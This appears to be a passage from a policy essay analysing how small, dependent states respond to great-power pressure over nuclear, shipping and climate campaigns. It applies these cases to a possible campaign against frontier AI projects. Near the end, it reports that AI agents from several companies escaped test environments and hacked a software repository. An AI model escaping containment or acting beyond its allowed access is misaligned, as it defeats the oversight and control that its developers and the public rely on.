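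When a provider state punishes a critic by cutting off AI services, its companies lose a paying customer, while a donor that cuts aid saves money. In this respect, ordinary AI subscriptions are more like trade than aid. Free licences for government ministries would be closer to the flexible aid that moved votes in the American data, and a government that had built its services on them would have more reason to be careful about criticising the provider state.

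Provider states can also reward cooperation with trade and government contracts. *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the United States imports more from countries newly elected to the UN Security Council, charges them lower duties and gives their contractors more federal business. The effect is concentrated among swing countries, and those whose sales grew most during their terms also voted and spoke more like the United States.

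China gave Costa Rica a $100 million football stadium after the two countries began trading, according to The Journalist's Resource. Cheap cloud credits or a promised data centre could similarly discourage a state from criticising AI projects. Neighbouring governments would have no threat to protest, and the recipient could describe its silence as ordinary diplomacy.

Most of this research looks at one powerful state at a time. Wu, Pan and Fu (2015) point out that studies of American and of Chinese influence don't show how other countries vote when the United States and China are on opposite sides. A campaign against all frontier AI projects would probably put the two on the same side, and no study has measured how dependent states behave in that case.

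## Dependent states in the campaign against nuclear weapons

The campaign for the nuclear ban treaty is the closest example of the United States and China being on the same side, because all nine nuclear-armed states oppose the treaty. Most of the treaty's members gave up little by joining. Some states had a lot to lose, and they behaved in different ways. Some of these relied on an ally's warheads for their defence, while others relied on a nuclear power for money, trade or a power station.

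### States under the umbrella

Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 33 umbrella states as of the end of 2025: the 29 NATO members without their own nuclear weapons; Australia, Japan and South Korea, which also rely on the United States; and Belarus, which relies on Russia. The monitor sorts every state by whether it has joined the treaty and, if not, by its most recent UN vote on the treaty.

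| Group | Number of states | Signed or ratified | Not joined, but voted in favour | Undecided | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Umbrella states | 33 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 31 |
| All other states | 155 | 99 | 41 | 11 | 4 |

The two undecided umbrella states are Australia and Belarus, and Norwegian People's Aid thinks both governments clearly support nuclear armament. So no umbrella state supports the treaty, while 140 of the 155 states outside the umbrella do.

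In 2017, the Netherlands was the only one of NATO's 29 members to take part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Chatham House's *NATO's concerns about TPNW* (2021) attributes Dutch participation largely to a motion in the country's parliament. The Netherlands still voted against the treaty.

NATO membership may not rule out joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns for the treaty, argues that a NATO member could join if it rejected the use or possession of nuclear weapons on its behalf, for instance in a footnote to alliance documents. No NATO member has tested this interpretation.

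Umbrella states may also stay out of the treaty because their leaders believe that nuclear weapons keep them safe, not because they fear offending Washington. In September 2020, 56 former leaders and ministers from 20 NATO countries, Japan and South Korea called on their successors to join. Some may have changed their minds after leaving office, but others may have supported joining while in office and felt unable to say so.

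Some umbrella states sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's parties, but none of the 31 that oppose the treaty attended the third, in March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. As these states felt a greater need for nuclear weapons, they wanted less contact with the campaign.

### What Washington told its allies in 2016

On 17 October 2016, ten days before a UN committee voted on whether to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper about the proposal. *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016), published by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), quotes parts of it. American officials described efforts to negotiate a ban as "fundamentally at odds with NATO's basic policies on deterrence". They asked allies to vote no, "not to merely abstain",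 and to stay out of any negotiations that followed. The Netherlands abstained, and every other NATO member voted no.

The paper probably changed few votes, because US allies had already cast all 22 votes against a ban in the UN working group that August. But American officials would be unlikely to have warned against abstaining unless they expected some allies to abstain. The paper may therefore have made allies that already opposed a ban firmer in their opposition.

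American officials also warned that a ban could affect states that never joined it, even before it took effect, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016). The United States objected because the ban might interfere with military cooperation, and it tried hardest to persuade the governments whose cooperation it needed.

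Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, voted in 2017 to adopt the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet then reported that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing could harm defence cooperation. Sweden announced in 2019 that it would not sign for the time being, and it joined NATO in 2024. According to Chatham House (2021), several other countries that cooperate with NATO joined the treaty, while those that declined often cited their security and their work with the alliance.

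Sweden had no formal nuclear guarantee to lose in 2017, but it valued American help in a future crisis. A small state that uses little AI today could be cautious for the same reason if it hopes to use much more later.

### The letter of October 2020

By October 2020 the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons had 47 parties and needed 50 to take effect. The United States then wrote to governments that had joined. The Associated Press obtained the letter and reported on it in *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*, published by the Los Angeles Times. American officials acknowledged each state's sovereign right to join, but wrote "you have made a strategic error" and urged it to withdraw. They also claimed that Russia, China, Britain, France and the NATO allies shared their opposition.

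No recipient of the letter withdrew, and every state that had ratified by then still appears on Norwegian People's Aid's list of parties from the end of 2025. Days after news of the letter broke, Jamaica and Nauru ratified on 23 October and Honduras on 24 October, bringing the total to 50. The Philippines, which has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, ratified in February 2021.

The American letter put little pressure on governments. The published passages contain no threat, and a government that obeyed would have embarrassed itself. According to NTI's summary, the withdrawal clause requires a party to decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and then wait twelve months. A government that withdrew because of the letter would have had trouble naming any other event as its reason.

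Pressure may have had more effect on governments that had not yet ratified, whose delays attract little notice. Twenty-seven states joined in the five years after the letter, compared with 47 in the first three years. But the most eager states joined first, and the pandemic slowed parliaments everywhere, so the lower rate is weak evidence of American influence. Nine states ratified in 2022 alone.

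### New Zealand in 1985

In 1984 New Zealand, which was in the ANZUS military alliance with the United States and Australia, elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. Early in 1985 the new government turned away the USS Buchanan, an American destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons. The US government would not say whether any ship was carrying them, so New Zealand could not accept the visit without risking breaking that promise.

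The United States cancelled military exercises with New Zealand and cut back the intelligence it shared. In 1986 it suspended its commitment to defend the country. New Zealand's parliament wrote the nuclear-free policy into law the following year, and no American warship visited again until 2016.

Washington withdrew the military cooperation that the refusal had disrupted and left the rest of the relationship mostly alone. It did not impose trade sanctions, although the United States was one of New Zealand's largest export markets and a tariff on lamb or dairy products would have hurt far more voters than a cancelled exercise. New Zealand could bear the loss because it had no hostile neighbours and kept its alliance with Australia. In the inequality, D appeared large, but most New Zealanders had little immediate need for what they lost.

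France was less restrained. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour to stop it from protesting against French nuclear tests. The sinking killed a photographer. New Zealand imprisoned two of the agents, and France obstructed some of New Zealand's food exports. Under a settlement in 1986, New Zealand transferred the agents to a French military base in the Pacific, and France apologized, paid compensation and agreed not to oppose New Zealand's butter sales to Britain. France used trade to get its agents back, not to punish New Zealand for criticizing its tests, but the nuclear dispute still led to trade pressure.

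New Zealand remained outside the American nuclear umbrella even after relations recovered, and it ratified the ban treaty in 2018. Losing that protection thus removed the main obstacle to condemning nuclear weapons. New Zealand's place in the Diffusion Rule's top tier suggests that the dispute did not permanently damage its standing with the United States.

### The Marshall Islands and its neighbours

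The Marshall Islands depends on the United States far more than New Zealand did. Under the Compact of Free Association, the United States defends the islands and provides much of the government's money. It also tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. It also sued the United States, which is responsible for its defense, in an American federal court. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead at the international court, because the other states had not accepted its jurisdiction. The court dismissed them in 2016, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. American courts also dismissed the separate case against the United States.

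The United States does not appear to have cut its funding afterward. It signed a new 20-year Compact with the Marshall Islands in 2023, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Marshall Islands*, and the agreement took effect the next year. But the United States had good reasons not to punish the Marshall Islands, because it tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll and wants to keep China out of the region. Most small states have nothing that the United States values as much.

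The Marshall Islands became more cautious about the ban treaty. It voted for the text in 2017, but the Arms Control Association's *States Hesitate to Sign Nuclear Ban Treaty* reports that its ambassador said this was not a decision to join, and that her government would consider the implications for the Compact. The cabinet approved signing and ratifying that October and sent the question to parliament, which never adopted the resolution. *TPNW in the Pacific* (2023), from APLN, a network of Asian and Pacific experts on nuclear policy, notes that the resolution itself raised possible legal problems with the Compact, including its provisions on the Kwajalein missile tests.

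In February, May and November 2025, the United States fired unarmed long-range missiles toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Norwegian People's Aid judges that hosting such tests helps another country develop nuclear weapons, which the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids. On that reading, the Marshall Islands would have to stop hosting the tests if it joined the treaty.

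Marshallese officials have other reasons for hesitating. One told Islands Business that joining the treaty would make her country responsible for cleaning up contamination that the United States caused. The treaty does require parties to clean up affected areas under their control, although it also preserves whatever duties other states have. *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Compact* (2018), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the islands would benefit because the treaty shares responsibility for helping victims. Individual politicians mattered too. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister behind the lawsuits, lost his seat in 2015 and died in August 2017.

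In March 2025 the Marshall Islands signed a different treaty, which makes the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. A journalist in Majuro, the capital, said that Washington had no objection, according to RNZ's *Concern US presence could run against Marshalls nuclear-free treaty* (2025). President Hilda Heine blamed her country's "unique historical and geopolitical circumstances" for its absence from the ban treaty and promised to review its position, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands signs treaty banning nuclear weapons in the South Pacific*.

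Palau and Micronesia also have Compacts with the United States, so the three countries can be roughly compared. All three rely on Washington for money and defence, but Palau ratified the ban treaty in 2018, the Marshall Islands is undecided, and Micronesia votes against the treaty at the UN. The missile range helps to explain why the Marshall Islands differs from Palau, but not why Micronesia, which has no such range, takes a harder line. With only three cases, the choices of particular leaders could account for the whole difference.

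### Kazakhstan and Bangladesh

Kazakhstan is a military ally of Russia and relies on it for much of its trade. The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests there. Kazakhstan ratified the ban treaty in 2019 and presided over the third meeting of parties in March 2025. In the opening remarks quoted in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025), its deputy foreign minister, Akan Rakhmetullin, called abolition "an imperative" and mentioned the tests, but named no nuclear power.

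Kazakhstan also leases Russia a missile range, Sary-Shagan. In April 2024 Russia fired a long-range missile at it, and Norwegian People's Aid concluded that Kazakhstan had broken the ban treaty by assisting the test. Russia appears not to have repeated the test there in 2025, so the group returned Kazakhstan to its list of compliant states. The Marshall Islands has stayed outside the treaty partly because of its missile range, while Kazakhstan joined and kept its range. Neither government has stopped its more powerful partner from using the range.

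Counting members could overstate the effect of a future AI campaign. A government could sign a treaty against frontier AI projects and still lease land to a company that trains frontier models.

Bangladesh depended on Russia for its first nuclear power station when it ratified the ban treaty in September 2019. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, had begun building the station, at Rooppur, and Russia had agreed to lend about $11.4 billion for it. The treaty does not prohibit civilian reactors, so Bangladesh could ratify it and keep the contract.

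Russia publicly criticized the treaty, but there is no sign that it threatened either country over joining. Both had condemned weapons that nine states own, not just Russia's, and Moscow may have thought this harmless. Their conduct therefore shows that dependent states will speak out when they expect little retaliation, but it does not show that they would defy a threat.

### Reliance on Washington and the non-proliferation rules

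Dependence did seem to matter when Washington wanted states to join a treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022), a political scientist, argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* that the United States did much to spread non-proliferation rules, including the NPT. States closely tied to the American-led order tended to accept the rules sooner and with less persuasion. Washington had to use high-level diplomacy, inducements or pressure to persuade the others.

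Cuba fits her argument well. It joined the NPT only in 2002, but it was among the first states to ratify the ban treaty, in January 2018. Japan fits it less well, because it took six years to ratify the NPT after signing it, despite its alliance with the United States. As in the studies of UN votes, friendship with Washington could also explain a quick ratification.

Gibbons's findings can be reconciled with the success of the ban treaty in two ways. The first is a difference in American effort. The United States promoted the NPT for decades, in many capitals and with rewards to offer. Its known efforts against the ban treaty outside its alliances were much smaller, and its 2020 letter came after the recipients had ratified. If it had worked on each government as patiently as it did over the NPT, more of them might have stayed out of the ban treaty.

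Washington had also made the later campaign easier to join by promoting the NPT. Regional commitments made it easier still. Figures from Norwegian People's Aid imply that, excluding nuclear-armed and umbrella states, 60 of the 104 members of nuclear-weapon-free zones had joined the ban treaty by the end of 2025, compared with 14 of the 51 other states. Governments that had already made similar promises were about twice as likely to join, though they may also have cared more about disarmament from the start. No comparable set of promises exists for AI.

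### Reliance on the weapon and reliance on its owner

Economic dependence on a nuclear power did not keep most states out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Over 74% of states in the Americas are parties, the highest share of any region, though many of their economies depend heavily on the United States. Mexico, which sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States, ratified the treaty in January 2018. However, almost every state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons has refused to join.

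A state counts as an umbrella state only if it accepts nuclear protection, so its government has usually already decided that the weapons are useful. The contrast with Mexico therefore reflects different views of the weapons' usefulness as well as different kinds of dependence. New Zealand is a useful exception because it chose to give up the umbrella, and Sweden is another because it acted cautiously before it had one.

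Norwegian People's Aid found 53 states that had not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons although they already complied with all its prohibitions, so being able to join without changing their conduct was not enough to bring them in. Some may lack the diplomats or legislative time to join, and the same shortages would hold back an AI campaign.

AI dependence could resemble either kind, depending on what a campaign asks for. If it asks only for a ban on superintelligence, a state that uses today's models is in roughly the same position as Bangladesh, because it buys a permitted product from a country whose other project it condemns. If the campaign asks for an end to all frontier training, a government that counts on each new model for economic growth or defence against hackers is closer to Estonia or Japan, because a successful campaign would end what it relies on.

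Governments that host frontier projects resemble the Marshall Islands. If a country's largest foreign investor trained models in its data centres, joining a treaty that banned such projects would force it to close them or break the treaty, as Kazakhstan did with its missile range. Few small states are in that position now, but a government that wants to stay free to join a ban would find it easier to refuse a project than to evict one.

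For most small states, dependence on AI today is probably more like Bangladesh's dependence than like reliance on the nuclear umbrella, because they use models for routine work and open-weight substitutes exist for much of it. It could become more like the umbrella as governments build public services around access to the newest models. Those governments would then have a much stronger reason to stay out of a campaign against frontier AI projects.

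Even a narrow campaign, however, would attack something both provider states value. The United States tolerated the ban treaty's growth outside its alliances, perhaps because it expected to keep its arsenal even if countries like Honduras joined. If it thought a campaign could slow American AI projects while Chinese ones continued, it might tell a small state how to vote beforehand, as it did with its NATO allies in 2016, instead of complaining afterwards.

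## Great-power pressure in other campaigns

In October 2025 the United States told members of a UN agency how to vote on a charge on ships' emissions and named the penalties for voting otherwise. It had also told its NATO allies how to vote in 2016, but without naming penalties. In three other recent disputes, a great power also tried to change a smaller country's public position. These were over a climate resolution that Vanuatu took to the UN General Assembly, Chinese suppliers for Costa Rica's 5G network, and the name of an office in Lithuania.

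### The charge on shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, spent several years negotiating its Net-Zero Framework. The framework would set a fuel standard that tightens over time and charge ships that emit too much, with the money helping to pay for cleaner ships and fuels. Members approved the draft in April 2025, after the American delegation had walked out. Adopting it in October would require a two-thirds majority. According to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*, 89% of the states that had voted in April and were entitled to vote on adoption were in favour.

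That August, four American cabinet secretaries warned other members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". A week before the final vote, three of them published a list of possible penalties, which The National Law Review's *The US Issues a Detailed Ultimatum* (2025) describes. The United States might close its ports to ships registered in countries that supported the framework, charge those ships extra fees, restrict visas for their crews, and impose sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies".

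American officials reportedly went further in private. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek interviewed nine anonymous diplomats involved in the talks for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. One Asian ambassador heard that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and a Jamaican negotiator heard that he would never be able to visit the United States again. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called several small Caribbean and Latin American governments to threaten retaliation. The diplomats said the Americans used their harshest language on smaller countries. The White House and the State Department denied making personal threats, but acknowledged derailing the deal and said they had been open about the penalties.

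On 17 October, before any vote on the framework, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. Its motion needed only a simple majority.

| | April 2025: approve the draft | October 2025: postpone adoption |
|---|---|---|
| For the framework | 63 | 49 (against postponing) |
| Against the framework | 16 | 57 (for postponing) |
| Abstained | 24 | 21 |

At least 14 of the 63 states that backed the draft in April did not oppose delaying it in October. The real number is higher, because several Pacific states that had rejected the draft as too weak and abstained in April also opposed the delay. But at least 24 more countries took part in October than in April, so the rise from 16 to 57 overstates how many changed sides.

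Climate Home News (2025) lists China, India, Colombia and Kenya among the April supporters that voted for delay. It also lists Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which earn money by registering foreign-owned ships. If American ports turned away ships registered in a country, those ships would soon move to another register, so the published threat was aimed at this income.

Threats don't explain every vote. In India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, researchers at University College London thought American and Saudi pressure was central but found the shift "difficult to decompose". Delegates from developing countries, including small islands, also worried about shipping costs and food security and did not know how the new fund would share out its money, according to Reccessary's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. PINA,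 a Pacific news agency, reports that Saudi Arabia and other oil states offered sweeteners to countries that voted against the plan. China probably had its own reasons, since Washington has little power to dictate its vote.

The framework has survived, but members still haven't adopted it. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon it, and the committee left the draft unchanged at its next session. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that in September observers thought about two-thirds of states supported a central pricing system. But further talks in November failed to settle the details, and the IMO postponed the decision again, to 2027. myMotherLode's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country would consider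 going to the International Court of Justice.

### Vanuatu's climate resolution

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, had already persuaded the General Assembly, with the support of 132 countries, to ask that court what international law requires of states on climate change. In July 2025 the judges answered that states have a legal obligation to act, and Vanuatu drafted a resolution endorsing their opinion.

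In February 2026 the State Department sent all American embassies and consulates a cable about Vanuatu's draft UN resolution on the International Court of Justice's climate ruling. Al Jazeera's *US pressures Vanuatu at UN over ICJ's landmark climate change ruling* quotes the cable as "strongly urging Vanuatu to immediately withdraw its draft resolution". There is no mention of a penalty in the quoted passage.

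Vanuatu did not withdraw the draft resolution. The Assembly had expected to vote by the end of March, but negotiations continued until 20 May, when it adopted the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Spirit Led Conservation's *UN climate vote exposes split over law* (2026), a blog post and so a weak source, lists Liberia among the eight, along with the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran. E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition* reports that the final text was weaker than the original. American lobbying may have contributed, though Canada also complained that the text described the court's opinion inaccurately.

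*UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists twelve countries that sponsored the resolution with Vanuatu. They include Jamaica and the Philippines, whose negotiators American officials had reportedly threatened at the London shipping talks, and Colombia and Kenya, which had voted for delay there. Singapore, which first raised the idea of adjourning those talks, was also a sponsor, as were the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau, despite their Compacts with the United States.

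These countries' dependence on the United States hardly changed in the seven months between the two votes, so dependence alone can't explain why Colombia and Kenya gave way in London and then helped lead a campaign that Washington opposed. But the resolution was not binding and imposed no charges. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, had also chosen the General Assembly because opponents could block progress at the UN's climate summits, according to Global Government Forum's *Draft UN resolution seeks to turn International Court of Justice decision*.

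### Visas in Costa Rica

In Costa Rica, the United States put pressure on individual politicians, because the government already agreed with Washington. In 2023, President Rodrigo Chaves barred Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from bidding to supply the country's 5G network. When Rubio visited in February 2025, he promised to work with Chaves to "impose costs" on people who used positions of authority against Costa Rica's interests.

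Two weeks later the United States revoked the visas of two opposition lawmakers, Johana Obando and Cynthia Córdoba, who had criticized the decision on Huawei. Córdoba blamed false claims linking her to a Chinese company, according to The Tico Times' *U.S. Revokes Visas of Two Costa Rican Lawmakers Amid Controversy* (2025). By July the president of the legislature, Rodrigo Arias, and a Supreme Court judge had also lost their visas. The San Juan Daily Star reports that at least 15 officials and private citizens lost visas in total.

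The reasons are hard to establish, because the American embassy does not comment on individual visas. Óscar Arias, Rodrigo's brother and a former president, opened diplomatic relations with China in 2007, but he lost his visa weeks after writing that Donald Trump behaved like "a Roman emperor" (Sobhan, 2025, *Former Costa Rican President Arias says US revoked visa*). In 2026 the United States also revoked the visas of directors of the newspaper La Nación. Mauricio Herrera, a former communications minister, told the Associated Press that Chaves's government had asked for this, according to WTOP. If he is right, Chaves's government was using American power against its critics.

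The press reports do not seem to mention anyone who changed their position after losing a visa. Others may have become more careful, which would be much harder to detect.

Washington gives up almost nothing by revoking a visa. The inequality used earlier measures the cost of retaliation as a share of GDP, so a cancelled visa counts as zero. But individuals decide whether to speak, and a diplomat with a child at an American university may care more about a visa than about a cloud contract. The inequality therefore understates what the few officials who would lead a campaign stand to lose.

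### Lithuania's dispute with China

In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese". Such offices in other EU countries use the name of the capital, Taipei, which avoids suggesting that Taiwan is a state. China withdrew its ambassador and downgraded diplomatic relations.

Beginning in December 2021, Chinese customs rejected Lithuanian goods. China also restricted imports from multinational companies that used Lithuanian parts, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS610*. Lithuania sold little to China directly, so the restrictions on multinationals may have mattered more, because they gave companies in friendly countries a reason to drop their Lithuanian suppliers. A state that provides AI could similarly press foreign cloud companies that depend on its chips to stop serving a country that campaigns against frontier AI.

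Beijing denied that there was an embargo and said that Chinese businesses had decided not to buy. The EU took the case to the World Trade Organization in 2022 but struggled to prove the embargo. LRT (2025), Lithuania's public broadcaster, reported that the Commission's lawyers were still struggling to do so when the case was suspended for a second time.

By November 2023, about two years after the trade block began, Lithuania's foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, was saying that it had ended. Exports suffered for roughly as long after a meeting with the Dalai Lama. The EU dropped its case in December 2025, when Lithuanian exports to China were back near their earlier level. According to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*, China was still restricting five categories of goods and two Lithuanian banks, and the two governments had not agreed on diplomatic representation.

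In February 2026 Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, consulted the government about normalizing relations with China (Hyndle-Hussein 2026, *Lithuania*). China had not won a quick reversal, but it had made the dispute unpleasant enough that Lithuania was looking for a way out even after its exports had recovered. Other governments had also seen that China could punish a country over the name of an office.

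### What made the shipping threats effective

Only the threats over shipping seem to have moved many governments quickly, probably in part because the penalties were specific. A minister in Panama could estimate roughly what losing access to American ports would cost, but the published demand to Vanuatu gave no basis for such an estimate. American officials also knew the date of the shipping vote in advance and could see afterwards how each country had voted. Knowing the date was not enough by itself, since the date of the General Assembly vote was also known.

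The option to delay probably mattered as much as the threats. The first emissions targets would not have applied until 2028, so postponing the decision for a year seemed to do each government little harm. A government could please Washington without saying that it had changed its mind. The University College London researchers found that, a week after the vote, many countries that had opposed adoption were negotiating how the charge should operate. Lithuania had no comparable option because the office was already open, and renaming it would have been a public retreat.

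Allies were of limited help against American pressure. The framework had 63 supporters in April, including most of the EU, but none of them could let a Jamaican negotiator into the United States or reopen an American port to Liberian ships. American officials also threatened European negotiators personally, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*. Greece and Cyprus abstained, so the EU did not vote as a bloc. Allies were more useful to Vanuatu because it needed only their votes.

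This weakens the earlier argument that a coalition protects its members. The United States threatened every supporter of the framework at once. None of these reports mentions it carrying out the threats against the 49 states that held out, so the argument may be right about what Washington would do. But ministers act on what they expect Washington to do, and a phone call that raised a minister's estimate of q from 2% to 10% would silence the state in the starting example.

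A treaty banning frontier AI projects would be vulnerable to great-power pressure in much the same way as the shipping charge. It would bind its members, cost American companies money, and require a final vote, which anyone could propose to postpone until the evidence was clearer. A General Assembly resolution condemning the projects would be closer to Vanuatu's resolution, and the same dependent states might well support it.

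But the comparison may be too optimistic. David Goldwyn, a former American energy official, said the shipping charge was "not a matter of dire national security" and called the response disproportionate. AI is a matter of national security for both the United States and China, so either might make specific threats even over a nonbinding resolution.

Four cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. The shipping vote differed from Vanuatu's in several ways at once, and the Costa Rican and Lithuanian disputes involved no international vote.

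### Threats that leave no record

All four disputes became known because somebody resisted or talked. Nine diplomats described the shipping threats to reporters, and someone leaked the cable about Vanuatu. The Costa Rican lawmakers announced that they had lost their visas, and Lithuania opened its office publicly. A government that dropped an idea after one private warning would not appear in any of these accounts.

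Threats can look much less effective than they are when the governments that give in stay silent. Suppose twenty governments consider joining a campaign and a provider state privately warns ten of them. Eight drop the idea without telling anyone, and the other two join and complain publicly about the warning. An outsider would know of two threats, both of which failed, when in fact eight out of ten succeeded.

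The bias can also run the other way. Journalists are more likely to report a dramatic success like the one in London than an ambassador's polite request that a foreign minister ignores. And a researcher who knows that hidden threats exist might attribute every government's silence to them, although many governments never wanted to speak. Other EU countries may have kept the name "Taipei" because China punished Lithuania, but they also used it before 2021.

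The shipping case is unusually informative because governments voted in April, before the United States published any threat of retaliation, and again after it named the penalties. But the United States had already walked out before the first vote, so some governments may have been cautious by then. Comparing early drafts with final texts, or lists of sponsors before and after a diplomatic visit, could reveal some pressure that doesn't show up in votes. Researchers can't make such comparisons for a ban on frontier AI projects until governments have taken a first position on one.

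## What small states have said about frontier AI

There was no treaty against frontier AI projects for governments to sign in 2026, but many governments took their first public position on the projects that year. Norway and Finland, which each have fewer than six million people, organized the most prominent joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models." They published it on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, and invited other governments to sign it.

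They acted after a series of accidents and warnings. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta then admitted to similar incidents. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill humanity by the end of the decade above 10%. Days later, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

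### Three requests

The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is under 250 words long. The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
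3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

They also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A government could sign this and keep buying the most advanced models.

The leaders cited warnings that AI development could outpace efforts to manage it, but they did not say how fast development should go or ask anyone to stop or slow down. Their call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). Their demand for mandatory testing is also weaker than it sounds, because they addressed it to companies, and only governments can make a test mandatory.

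The signatories also named no company or country, even when they mentioned AI systems that had broken into real-world systems. They welcomed "recently launched initiatives" to manage the risks, and that week's initiatives included safety proposals from OpenAI. Stigmatizing frontier AI developers would start with a label for them, and the signatories used none.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear programmes and does not condemn countries for having them. The September call therefore resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

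### Who signed

The first list has 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. But the Romanian site DCNews, citing Politico, counted 22 countries, and the day after the launch Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 plus the Commission. One more government may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice. The organizers left the list open to other leaders.

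Eight of the 20 are larger or more powerful states: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The other 12 are small states, if Kenya and Kazakhstan count as small.

| Small-state signatory | Tier in the 2025 Diffusion Rule | Nuclear ban treaty, end of 2025 | Signed the Paris declaration of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Top | Opposed (umbrella state) | Yes |
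| Finland | Top | Opposed (umbrella state) | Yes |
| Denmark | Top | Opposed (umbrella state) | No |
| Ireland | Top | Party | No |
| Iceland | Middle | Opposed (umbrella state) | No |
| Estonia | Middle | Opposed (umbrella state) | No |
| Latvia | Middle | Opposed (umbrella state) | No |
| Moldova | Middle | Not joined | No |
| Singapore | Middle | Not joined | No |
| Kenya | Middle | Not joined | No |
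| Kazakhstan | Middle | Party | No |
| Bahrain | Middle | Not joined | Yes |

The tiers are useful here mainly as a sign of how far Washington trusted each government. Nine of the 18 top-tier partners signed the call, compared with 11 of roughly 150 countries in the middle tier and none in the bottom one. Governments close to Washington may have felt safer speaking. But Norway and Finland also had little time and probably turned first to governments they knew well. Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad about AI on 16 September, five days before the launch, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Eleven of the 20 signatories are European, not counting Turkey.

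No state in the bottom tier signed, which also suggests that fear alone does not explain why states stayed out. Cuba and Nicaragua buy very little American AI and were already under American embargoes, so they had almost nothing to lose by signing. Either nobody asked them to sign or they did not want to.

Only three of the nuclear ban treaty's 74 parties signed the AI call (Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa), compared with 12 of the 33 umbrella states. Austria, New Zealand, Mexico and Costa Rica all belong to the treaty, but none was among the first signatories. Neither was any other country in Latin America or the Caribbean, where the treaty has its strongest support.

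The September call's list of signatories partly reflects whom the organizers know. The call resembles the smaller measures that umbrella states preferred to a nuclear ban in 2016. Campaigners against frontier AI projects therefore could not assume that its signatories would join them, and would have to recruit most of the nuclear treaty's members from scratch.

Dependence did not prevent these twelve governments from signing a mild statement. Kazakhstan signed even though its buyers need an American licence for advanced chips. Singapore relies on American and Chinese cloud services, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed and then defended the decision on Facebook. He said that Singapore wanted to use AI for its people's benefit, and that safeguards would need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

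Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to Pax Silica. They signed the call a month after the leak of the draft American letter that would bar members from joining initiatives with conflicting expectations. The institution proposed in the call might one day conflict with Pax Silica, but both governments evidently thought it was safe to explore the idea.

### The debate in the General Assembly

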